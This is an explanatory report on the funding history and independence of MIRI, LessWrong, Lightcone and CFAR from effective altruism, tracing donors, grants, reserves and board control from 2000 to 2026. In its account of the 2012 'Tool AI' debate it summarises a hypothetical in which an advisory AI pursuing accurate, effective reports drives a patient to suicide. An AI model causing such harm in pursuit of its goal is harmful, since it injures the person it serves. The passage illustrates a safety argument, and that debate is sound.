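# How independent MIRI, LessWrong and Lightcone are from effective altruism

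## The organizations, the two movements and what independence would mean

Lightcone Infrastructure is the nonprofit that runs the website LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Together with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they include some of the oldest institutions in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. All of them belong to the rationalist community, the network of people and institutions that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong from about 2006 on. Much of the money in AI safety, however, has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that took its name in 2011 and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The two communities share members, donors and concerns, and outsiders often take them for one. If the rationalist organizations don't depend on EA for money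 and direction, AI safety has at least two bases of support rather than one.

### The organizations

MIRI is the oldest of the three. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main EA discussion site, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became MIRI in 2013. For two decades its staff mostly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, but they now want nobody to build it. In its year-end appeal, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven, counting Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, and a governance team that drafts treaty text and briefs policymakers. MIRI still does a little technical research. The communications team spent most of 2025 on Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.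 By June 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing*, its writers were also publishing AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service, seven days a week.

LessWrong is a public forum for long posts and comments, many of them now about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, described its history in an application on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations. He wrote that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, that he and others at MIRI stopped maintaining it around 2012, and that by 2016 it was "basically dead". Habryka rebuilt the software from scratch in 2017. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for the year, but warned that AI agents have made such counts less reliable. The moderators now spend much of their time sifting machine-written submissions.

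The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a subset of LessWrong for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. According to Lightcone, newcomers had previously needed 200 hours or more to learn the field from public material, because a few researchers shared the core ideas in conversation. The forum shares LessWrong's staff, so it is as independent of effective altruism as Lightcone is.

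Lightcone does more than run websites. It owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in a renovated Berkeley hotel, and it built the site for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It also wrote grantmaking software, and its programmers wrote much of the code behind the EA Forum, according to a Lightcone Infrastructure funding notice. Lightcone began as a team inside the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and became a separate nonprofit around 2024.

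CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at four-and-a-half-day retreats with about 25 guests each. According to CFAR (2025), it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. It has since resumed workshops and scheduled the latest for September 30 to October 4, 2026, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its instructors, once mostly full-time, now work a few hours a week.

### The funders

The largest donor to EA causes is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff, and the couple work through a separate grantmaker that they co-founded and that Tuna chairs. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said they began funding AI safety in 2015.

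That grantmaker began as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On November 18, 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the new name to a change in the organization's work. For most of its history the staff had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders treated the two as the same. Now the organization wants other donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million of their money. Good Ventures remains the main partner. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put total giving up to September 2026 at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. That figure includes much of the $2 billion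 the organization was on track to give away in 2026. Grants from before November 2025 carry the old name.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-Process, which combines the judgments of several evaluators. EA Funds pools donations from people in the EA community. One of its funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, made a grant to Lightcone in 2025 and is now merging into the Centre for Effective Altruism. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave money for most of 2022 and closed when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

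The rest are individuals, some of them very rich. MIRI (2017) announced a gift of $1.01 million, its largest up to then, from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Lightcone says the people who have given to it or urged others to give include Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

### Two movements with different aims

Rationalists try to form true beliefs, notice their own biases and choose well. Someone can apply these skills to poker or a start-up and still be a good rationalist, but helping others is essential to effective altruism. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described EA's goal to Smith as "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible".

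In practice the aims were mixed for years, most clearly at CFAR. Anna Salamon, who leads it, wrote in its December 2025 fundraising post that from 2012 to 2020 many guests came to get more rational so that they could be better effective altruists, and that some of the staff sometimes wanted them there for much the same reason. Most donations in that period came from people worried about AI, partly because CFAR recruited for MIRI. Salamon now says that CFAR is not an EA organization, though EA has helped it, and she no longer promises donors or guests any long-run benefit for AI safety. She remembers the earlier community around *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, as broader and less of a school of thought than what followed.

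MIRI is older than both EA and the rationalist community, which formed around essays by MIRI's co-founder some years after MIRI was founded.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Atkinses and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 2006–2007 | Readers begin to gather around *Overcoming Bias* |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2011 | Effective altruism takes its name; GiveWell Labs starts |
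| 2012 | CFAR starts its workshops |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes Open Philanthropy |
| 2015 | Moskovitz and Tuna begin to fund AI safety |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell; Habryka rebuilds LessWrong |
| 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens |
| 2020 | CFAR's first active period ends |
| 2022 | FTX and its Future Fund collapse |
| 2024 | Good Ventures stops funding the rationality community; MIRI turns to public advocacy |
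| 2025 | CFAR resumes workshops; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Moskovitz gives MIRI $10 million |

### Four tests of independence

An organization may well be independent of effective altruism in one sense but not in another. Four tests distinguish these senses.

An organization passes the *origin* test if it existed before EA or would exist without it. MIRI predates EA by eleven years and LessWrong by two, so both pass. LessWrong's case is weaker because the site in use today is the 2017 rebuild, and by then EA was six years old and Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety work. CFAR, the Alignment Forum and Lightcone all came after EA began in 2011, so whether they pass depends on who had the idea for them and whether someone else would have paid.

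Reserves give a first indication of whether each organization would survive losing its EA-linked funders. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million and a likely 2026 budget of $8 million, enough for about fifteen months without income. Gifts since then have roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Lightcone had less than a month's money in December 2025. Habryka wrote that Lightcone would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it received less than $1.4 million in donations. By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155. CFAR could sell a venue it owns in Bodega Bay and live on the proceeds for a few years.

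The answer also depends on what counts as surviving. Habryka promised to find a home for LessWrong's archive if Lightcone closed, but he did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. The essays would outlast the institution, and a reader who cares only about the essays might count that as survival.

*Control.* Who appoints the board, and who sets the strategy? In many American nonprofits the sitting directors elect new ones, so a founding circle can keep hold of an organization for decades whoever pays for it. MIRI's *Team* lists five directors: Yudkowsky, Soares, Salamon of CFAR, Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans. The page shows nobody sitting on behalf of a grantmaker. (Borgeson and Evans do appear among the larger donors whom MIRI thanks for its 2025 drive, so money and control are not strangers there.)

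A funder can influence an organization without holding a board seat. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) divides $2.96 million into $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy thus decided which parts of Lightcone's work it would continue to fund, although no director changed. Assessing control therefore requires examining the terms of grants as well as the list of board members.

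*Dissent.* This test is whether the organization can attack EA leaders in public and carry on. The useful cases are those where the critic was receiving EA money at the time or hoped to, because harsh criticism from a group with nothing to lose is weak evidence of independence. Cause is also hard to establish. A grant that ends after a quarrel may have ended for some other reason, and a funder may avoid a group because of its reputation without minding its criticism. Lightcone gives the second kind of explanation for its lost grants. It says that staff at Coefficient Giving still rate its work highly but cannot recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational constraints. Outsiders can still check whether an organization kept its staff and kept speaking out.

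### Independence from a movement and from a donor

Independence from EA is different from independence from any one donor. A research group funded entirely by a billionaire with no ties to EA would be independent of EA, but it could close if he withdrew his money. Lightcone is far from that extreme, since hundreds of individuals give to it and Lighthaven earns revenue, but Lightcone says SFF is the only large philanthropic foundation still able to fund its work. Replacing Open Philanthropy with Tallinn may make Lightcone less dependent on EA without making it less dependent on wealthy donors.

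It may not even reduce dependence on EA, depending on who counts as an "EA-linked funder". In the narrow sense, the term covers Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy under either name, EA Funds and the FTX Future Fund. Berger keeps some distance from the EA label, which he says "definitely has a lot of baggage", but he told Smith in the same answer that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure". Open Philanthropy has handled MIRI under that heading too. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) names a Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator of a $2,652,500 grant. The broad sense adds donors who fund EA organizations or work closely with them. This includes Tallinn, who has backed both EA and rationalist groups, and, through him, SFF.

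Whether we use the narrow or the broad sense makes little difference for MIRI's earlier history. By the EA Forum's count, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, over $670,000 from EA Funds and nearly $900,000 from SFF by July 2022. The narrow sense covers the first two, which make up about 94% of the total from these three funders.

MIRI raised about $16.3 million between December 2025 and early 2026: $1.8 million from some 350 individual donors, $1.6 million from SFF, $2.9 million from one anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz. MIRI credits the $10 million to Moskovitz by name and mentions neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, so none of the $16.3 million is EA-linked under a literal reading of the narrow list. If Moskovitz and his foundation count as one donor, the EA-linked share is 61%. It rises to 71% with SFF included, as the broad sense requires,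 and would be 89% if the anonymous donor also turned out to have EA ties.

A figure of zero is hard to defend, since the gift and the foundation draw on the same fortune. But the broad sense covers nearly everyone who might plausibly fund MIRI or LessWrong, because nearly all wealthy people who worry about AI have probably given to an EA group at some point. The rationalist organizations could then fail the money test whatever they did. Coefficient Giving's new model makes the narrow sense less clear too, because a grant from one of its funds may now include money from donors with no interest in effective altruism.

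## The Singularity Institute's first donors, 2000 to 2012

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, took no EA money in its first years because EA funding did not yet exist. A few donors from the technology business supported it, later joined by readers of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Their funding is the best evidence that the rationalist movement has origins separate from EA, provided the donors were as independent of EA as the dates suggest.

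### An institute to build AI

Yudkowsky was 20 when he and the Atkinses founded the institute on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki. The founders wanted to bring about the "Singularity", the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. The institute gave its purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It started work in 2001 on Flare, a programming language for building this AI, and cancelled the project in 2003.

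The institute's concern about the dangers of AI grew gradually. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2007 the institute rewrote its official purpose to specify "safe, stable" AI, and in 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. It still intended to build AI. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that they were laying the groundwork for a friendly AI project that could one day cost several million dollars a year, according to his notes on the conversation (Karnofsky 2011).

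The amount the Atkinses gave is hard to estimate. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the institute's filings for 2002 to 2009, reports that the institute stated on its returns that no public funds went into those grants, because he was also an officer. Private backers must therefore have covered them. The Atkinses are the most likely source, but neither appears in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists people who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be recognized. The sums were small in any case. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

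### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of the year it had the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. From December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006, Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000, and donors gave enough to reach that limit. His $100,000 was three times the institute's balance a year earlier. He joined its board of advisors before the drive ended.

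In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The institute also announced a $400,000 Matching Challenge that year. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) credited the whole match to Thiel, but in the announcement it quoted, the institute thanked several "matching fund donors". Thiel's recorded gift for the year is less than a third of $400,000, so either other people gave much of the matching money or the drive fell short. Both may be true, since one supporter later remembered a total of about $270,000.

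Thiel also tried to get other rich people to donate. At an evening he called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", his foundation offered to match each guest's donations to eight unusual nonprofits, including the Singularity Institute, up to $1,000 per nonprofit. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 people came. On that estimate, the institute could have received at most about $200,000 from the match.

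Thiel also founded the Singularity Summit with the institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2006, as a yearly conference first held at Stanford. The second Summit opened with a party for perhaps a hundred guests at Thiel's San Francisco house, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. On a panel with Yudkowsky in 2009, Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", The New Atlantis reported.

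The Summit raised little money for the institute. It cost $101,577 in 2007, when entry was still free. The institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors in 2008, and the event first made a surplus in 2010. Staff told Karnofsky it was only slightly profitable.

The Summit did more by introducing people to the subject. Timelines credits it with a key part in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested, and he went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. ProPublica's summary of the institute's filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, shows $332,324 from sales of assets in the return for that year. If most of that was the price of the Summit, the sale brought in more than Thiel is recorded as giving in any single year. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's executive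 producer from 2010 to 2012, later organized some of the EA Global conferences, which inherited some of the Summit's features.

### Blog readers and Jaan Tallinn

The institute's need for staff is one reason the rationalist community exists. In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. That plan probably grew into the Sequences, a long series of essays that he published first on *Overcoming Bias*, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and then on LessWrong. By 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key place to recruit. Many of the young people in its Visiting Fellows program had first heard of it there. The program cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. Several of the larger donors first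 came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky began in 2010.

LessWrong readers were useful to the Singularity Institute as recruits before they were useful as donors. One reader had expected futurism enthusiasts and "small scale rationalists" to be paying for most of the institute's work, but found that a few big donors were, and admitted in the post *SIAI* to having been "out to lunch". In a comment under the post, a fundraiser for the institute lamented that its page on Facebook's charity application was stuck at $9,606.

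Small gifts, however, mattered legally more than their size suggests, because they made it easier for the institute to accept large ones. An American public charity normally has to get a minimum share of its support from the general public, and only part of a very large gift counts toward that share. The institute warned supporters in these years that it was running short of public support.

Tallinn became a donor near the end of this period. According to the institute's staff, he had first spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and found nobody. His earliest gift with a firm date was in a drive from December 21, 2010 to January 20, 2011, when he and Edwin Evans, now a MIRI director, matched donations up to $125,000. If other donors used the whole match, the drive raised $250,000 in a month, as much as Thiel had given in about a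 year. MIRI now puts Tallinn's lifetime total at $1,631,447, only $4,447 more than the Thiel Foundation's, but his total includes gifts made after he became a large grantmaker.

By then some donors also had seats on the board. In November 2009 Labenz, then an intern, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. Most of the board changed afterwards. A commenter on *SIAI* wrote in 2011 that it now consisted of "three major recent donors", Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's president. The directors could check the bank accounts at any time and reviewed the transactions every month. Three donors on a board of five could outvote the founder, which is more formal power than any grantmaker appears to have at MIRI today.

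### The largest donor's share

The published figures show only that Thiel gave between 19% and 39% of the institute's donations in 2007. He gave $125,000, and he, Zahra and Cartmell together gave $323,000, which was most of the year's total. His share would have been 39% if the three had been the only donors, and 19% if they had given only half the total. Zahra gave almost as much as Thiel, so losing either of them would have hurt the institute about equally.

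The returns are more informative from 2010 on.

| Year | Contributions | Program income | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share 36% to 50%. They were quoting from memory, and Labenz later wrote that receipts for 2010 would be higher than the 2009 figure. If Thiel gave the whole $250,000 in calendar 2010, he supplied 33% of that year's contributions and 27% of its revenue.

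On those numbers, the institute would still have covered its 2010 costs without Thiel's donations, with about $20,000 to spare. It depended on him less than its reputation as his project suggests, but it would have had little to fall back on if a second donor had also stopped giving. Its net assets at the end of the year were $439,831, or about eight months' spending.

Answering a question about his salary in 2011, Yudkowsky wrote that future civilizations would find it stupid that humanity had spent less than a million dollars a year on the institute.

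### Why Thiel left

Thiel kept giving until 2015. He explained his disenchantment in a talk at the Oxford Union, roughly transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). In the early 2000s, he said, the institute had pushed an "accelerationist utopian" technology and wanted faster progress with a little care. When he got back in touch with people there around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he felt that the group had become an "escapist Burning Man camp" and gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He saw confirmation in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which declared that humanity would not solve the alignment problem.

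This explanation fits the institute's mood in later years better than it fits the dates. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about superintelligence before Thiel's first gift. When Thiel gave $250,000 in about 2010, the institute's stated purpose already included helping humanity survive future technology. The rest of the program changed between then and 2015. The institute sold the Summit, and in 2013 it cut back public outreach and turned to mathematical research on friendly AI. A donor who had come for the conferences and the optimism would have found much less of either. The "Death with Dignity" post came seven years after Thiel stopped giving, so it can at most have reinforced an opinion he already held.

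Thiel may also have found the subject less urgent than Yudkowsky did. In an earlier lecture on his book *Zero to One*, someone asked him whether he feared AI as much as Elon Musk did. He answered that he was "super pro-technology" and that the arrival of a general AI, like aliens landing, would be a political question more than an economic one. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, a LessWrong post with a transcript, sums up his view as concern about something very distant.

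Contributions to MIRI did not fall when Thiel stopped giving. ProPublica lists $1,584,114 in 2015 and $2,277,661 in 2016. Without Open Philanthropy's first grant, $500,000 in 2016, they would still have grown by about 12%. By then Thiel was one of many donors.

### How much of the money came before EA

EA grew out of several organizations before it got its name in 2011. GiveWell started in 2007, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, followed in 2009.

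| Donors | First dated support | What existed of EA |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' backers | 2000–2005 | Nothing |
| Thiel | December 2005 | Nothing |
| Zahra and Cartmell | 2007 | GiveWell, in its first year |
| LessWrong readers | From 2009 | GiveWell and, by the end of 2009, Giving What We Can |
| Tallinn and Evans | December 2010 | Both organizations, but no common name |

The founders' backers and Thiel can accurately be called "pre-EA" donors, because EA did not introduce them to the institute or vouch for it. But their gifts may not all have been pre-EA. Thiel's gifts with known dates up to early 2011 total $475,000, out of a lifetime total of $1,627,000 that may include matching funds. Some of the remaining $1,152,000 dates from 2008 and 2009, but much of it could have arrived after EA got its name. Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on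 AI and Racing with China*, a transcript of a 2024 podcast.

The label is more misleading for LessWrong's readers. In 2009 the institute was already recommending the site as preparation for thinking carefully about "optimal philanthropy", which is close to what EA would soon be about. One reader spent much of their spare time studying tax returns before deciding whether to donate, asked how the institute would measure its results, and planned to consult GiveWell about how to judge it (*SIAI*). An effective altruist in 2015 would have done much the same. These donors gave before effective altruism had its name, but many of them probably belonged to the group that EA drew its first members from.

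Tallinn became concerned about AI risk through the institute's own arguments. In February 2011 its staff offered him to GiveWell as a reference. Karnofsky, who had not known that Tallinn supported the institute, said that talking to him might change his mind. They corresponded that May and June, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was on their first call. A Singularity Institute donor was therefore explaining AI risk to GiveWell, one of EA's founding organizations, before there is any record of GiveWell bringing the institute a donor.

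The institute was not waiting for GiveWell's approval either. Its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, and he understood that they were not yet asking for a recommendation. In May 2012 he publicly explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Contributions to the institute rose by about half that year, to just over $1 million.

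## MIRI from GiveWell's criticism to Open Philanthropy's grants, 2012 to 2020

Karnofsky published his case against the Singularity Institute in May 2012 on LessWrong, where its supporters would see it. GiveWell (2010) had already told its blog readers that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, although its people shared many of GiveWell's values. By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause, and readers kept asking about the institute. By 2020 GiveWell Labs had become Open Philanthropy and was covering about 60% of MIRI's planned budget.

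### The case against donating

The institute hoped to find a theory of "Friendliness" that would let programmers give a superintelligent AI goals compatible with human welfare. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky argued that turning on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. He reasoned that a small mistake in the goals, the proof or the AI's model of the world would be enough, and that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

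Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes, shows the user the best one and stops there. He called software that goes on to carry out its own plan an "agent". Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he expected the same of a general AI. Such a tool might help so much with the safety problem that the institute's theory would become unnecessary. He argued that by encouraging people to build agents, the institute was raising the risk it wanted to reduce.

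Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, because specialized AI programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that nothing written in 2012 would still apply. He had earlier compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

The rest of the post was about the organization. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, he wrote, but they had no successful businesses or prestigious awards to show for it. They published little, and the core staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. Supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers, but he suspected that both men backed the institute because of the Summit, or to promote ambitious technology, without sharing its fears. The 2009 theft also bothered him.

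He advised donors not to give to the institute. Those who cared about human extinction could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor chooses a recipient, and wait for a better option. He did not want the institute to lose all its funding, and he called extinction risk a promising cause that GiveWell Labs would investigate.

The people Karnofsky thanked for reading a draft included three who were later involved in the grants to MIRI. Cari Tuna's foundation paid for the grants, Nick Beckstead led the investigation for the first one, and Dario Amodei helped review MIRI's papers for it.

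### The institute's answer

Yudkowsky responded to the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He wrote that a program that only makes suggestions sounds safe when described in English but becomes dangerous once someone has to write down the mathematics. Suppose a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and its goal is to give reports that are accurate and get results. It might truthfully tell the patient that death is certain and close, leading the patient to commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that asking for plans people can check would not help much either, because people could not verify for themselves that a proposed DNA sequence would make a protein that cures cancer. He concluded that a team building a tool would need nearly the same experts as a team building an agent.

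He also disputed the claim that software naturally stops at giving advice. Cars apply stability control and trading programs buy and sell without waiting for anyone's approval. This seems to be his best point, because it does not depend on any theory of superintelligence. A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that once a script answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

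The institute largely accepted the criticism of how it was run. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, had read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered by the institute in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization.

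The institute had already tightened its financial controls after the theft. In the comments under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books, and offered to reserve donations for that purpose. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and the institute's three replies came to 13,940. Karnofsky answered that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

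The institute's turn to technical research in 2013 addressed Karnofsky's complaint about blog posts and training. He probably deserves only part of the credit, because Muehlhauser had arrived in September 2011 and the institute was already moving its rationality training into a separate organization when Karnofsky's post appeared. The institute kept talking to Karnofsky, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser told him that he was trying grant writing to see whether it worked.

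MIRI grew without GiveWell's approval. Its summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. The drive accounted for about 40% of the year's contributions.

### The 2016 review

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for one year. The investigation was large for a grant of that size. MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered its best recent work. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the work. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda alone.

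That agenda, "Agent Foundations", was about how an ideal reasoner should handle problems that standard theories of reasoning leave out. One of the papers showed how a proof-checking system can reason about its own proofs, up to a depth its users set in advance. This could matter to a program that must check a new version of itself before installing it. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. An internal reviewer called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because future AI systems probably won't work by proving theorems.

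The other papers got worse reviews. One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

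MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed that "Inductive Coherence" was not compelling on its own. He said it was valuable because it led to "logical induction", a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. For example, after seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions that reviews of individual papers could not settle: how hard it is to make an AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and how much basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

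Because of the reviews, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave MIRI some money because it was unsure of its verdict and wanted more kinds of safety research. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

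Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified giving MIRI anything from zero to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount that would best signal its attitude to MIRI. MIRI had more than a year's spending in reserve, so it could have managed without the grant.

### The grants of 2017 to 2020

| Grant | Amount | Term | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
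| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Staff judgment after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Aim of about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Committee's averaged votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Committee's averaged votes |

Logical induction was also the main reason for the larger grant in 2017. The outside reviewers had not seen it in 2016, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. When MIRI released the result, a highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy said this made it much more plausible that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical, so the decision relied heavily on one favorable review. Open Philanthropy had also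 made more grants in AI safety by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

In 2019 a committee began setting the grant amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and outside advisers read material from the grantees, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It admitted that it struggled to understand these organizations well enough to oversee them, given how much of their money it supplied, and that other donors sometimes thought it had investigated them more deeply than it had.

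The committee's first grant to MIRI ran alongside the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy increased the committee's grant in November 2019. The increase was probably about $500,000, since MIRI later described $1.06 million as half of the 2019 grant.

Open Philanthropy's public explanations became much shorter as the grants grew. It published a long assessment with the $500,000 grant, along with the reviews themselves. For the $7.7 million grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had chosen the figure. Outsiders could not tell from this why MIRI should now get nearly three times as much a year.

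### Ben Delo's share

MIRI (2020) announced in April that $1.46 million of the new grant came through Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) had said that Delo would initially provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to give away. Good Ventures recorded the 2020 grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the full amount.

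Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with Delo after prosecutors charged him, and said it had not received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for all the grants he had been expected to support. The lower figure at Good Ventures therefore seems to be left over from the original plan, and the whole $7.7 million counts as EA-linked money in the narrow sense. Had Delo paid his share, it would still have counted in the broad sense, since he had joined Giving What We Can and found Open Philanthropy through an EA advisory group.

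### Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's money

If MIRI received the whole first grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy supplied 22% of that year's contributions. From October 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to fund about half of MIRI's budget. The new grant, together with $1.06 million still due from 2019, gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60% of its expected budgets. On the known figures, MIRI now relied more on Open Philanthropy than it ever had on Thiel, who had supplied at most half of its money around 2010.

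The percentages after 2016 are shares of MIRI's planned spending. MIRI also received large cryptocurrency gifts in this period, so Open Philanthropy's share of its actual income was probably lower in some years.

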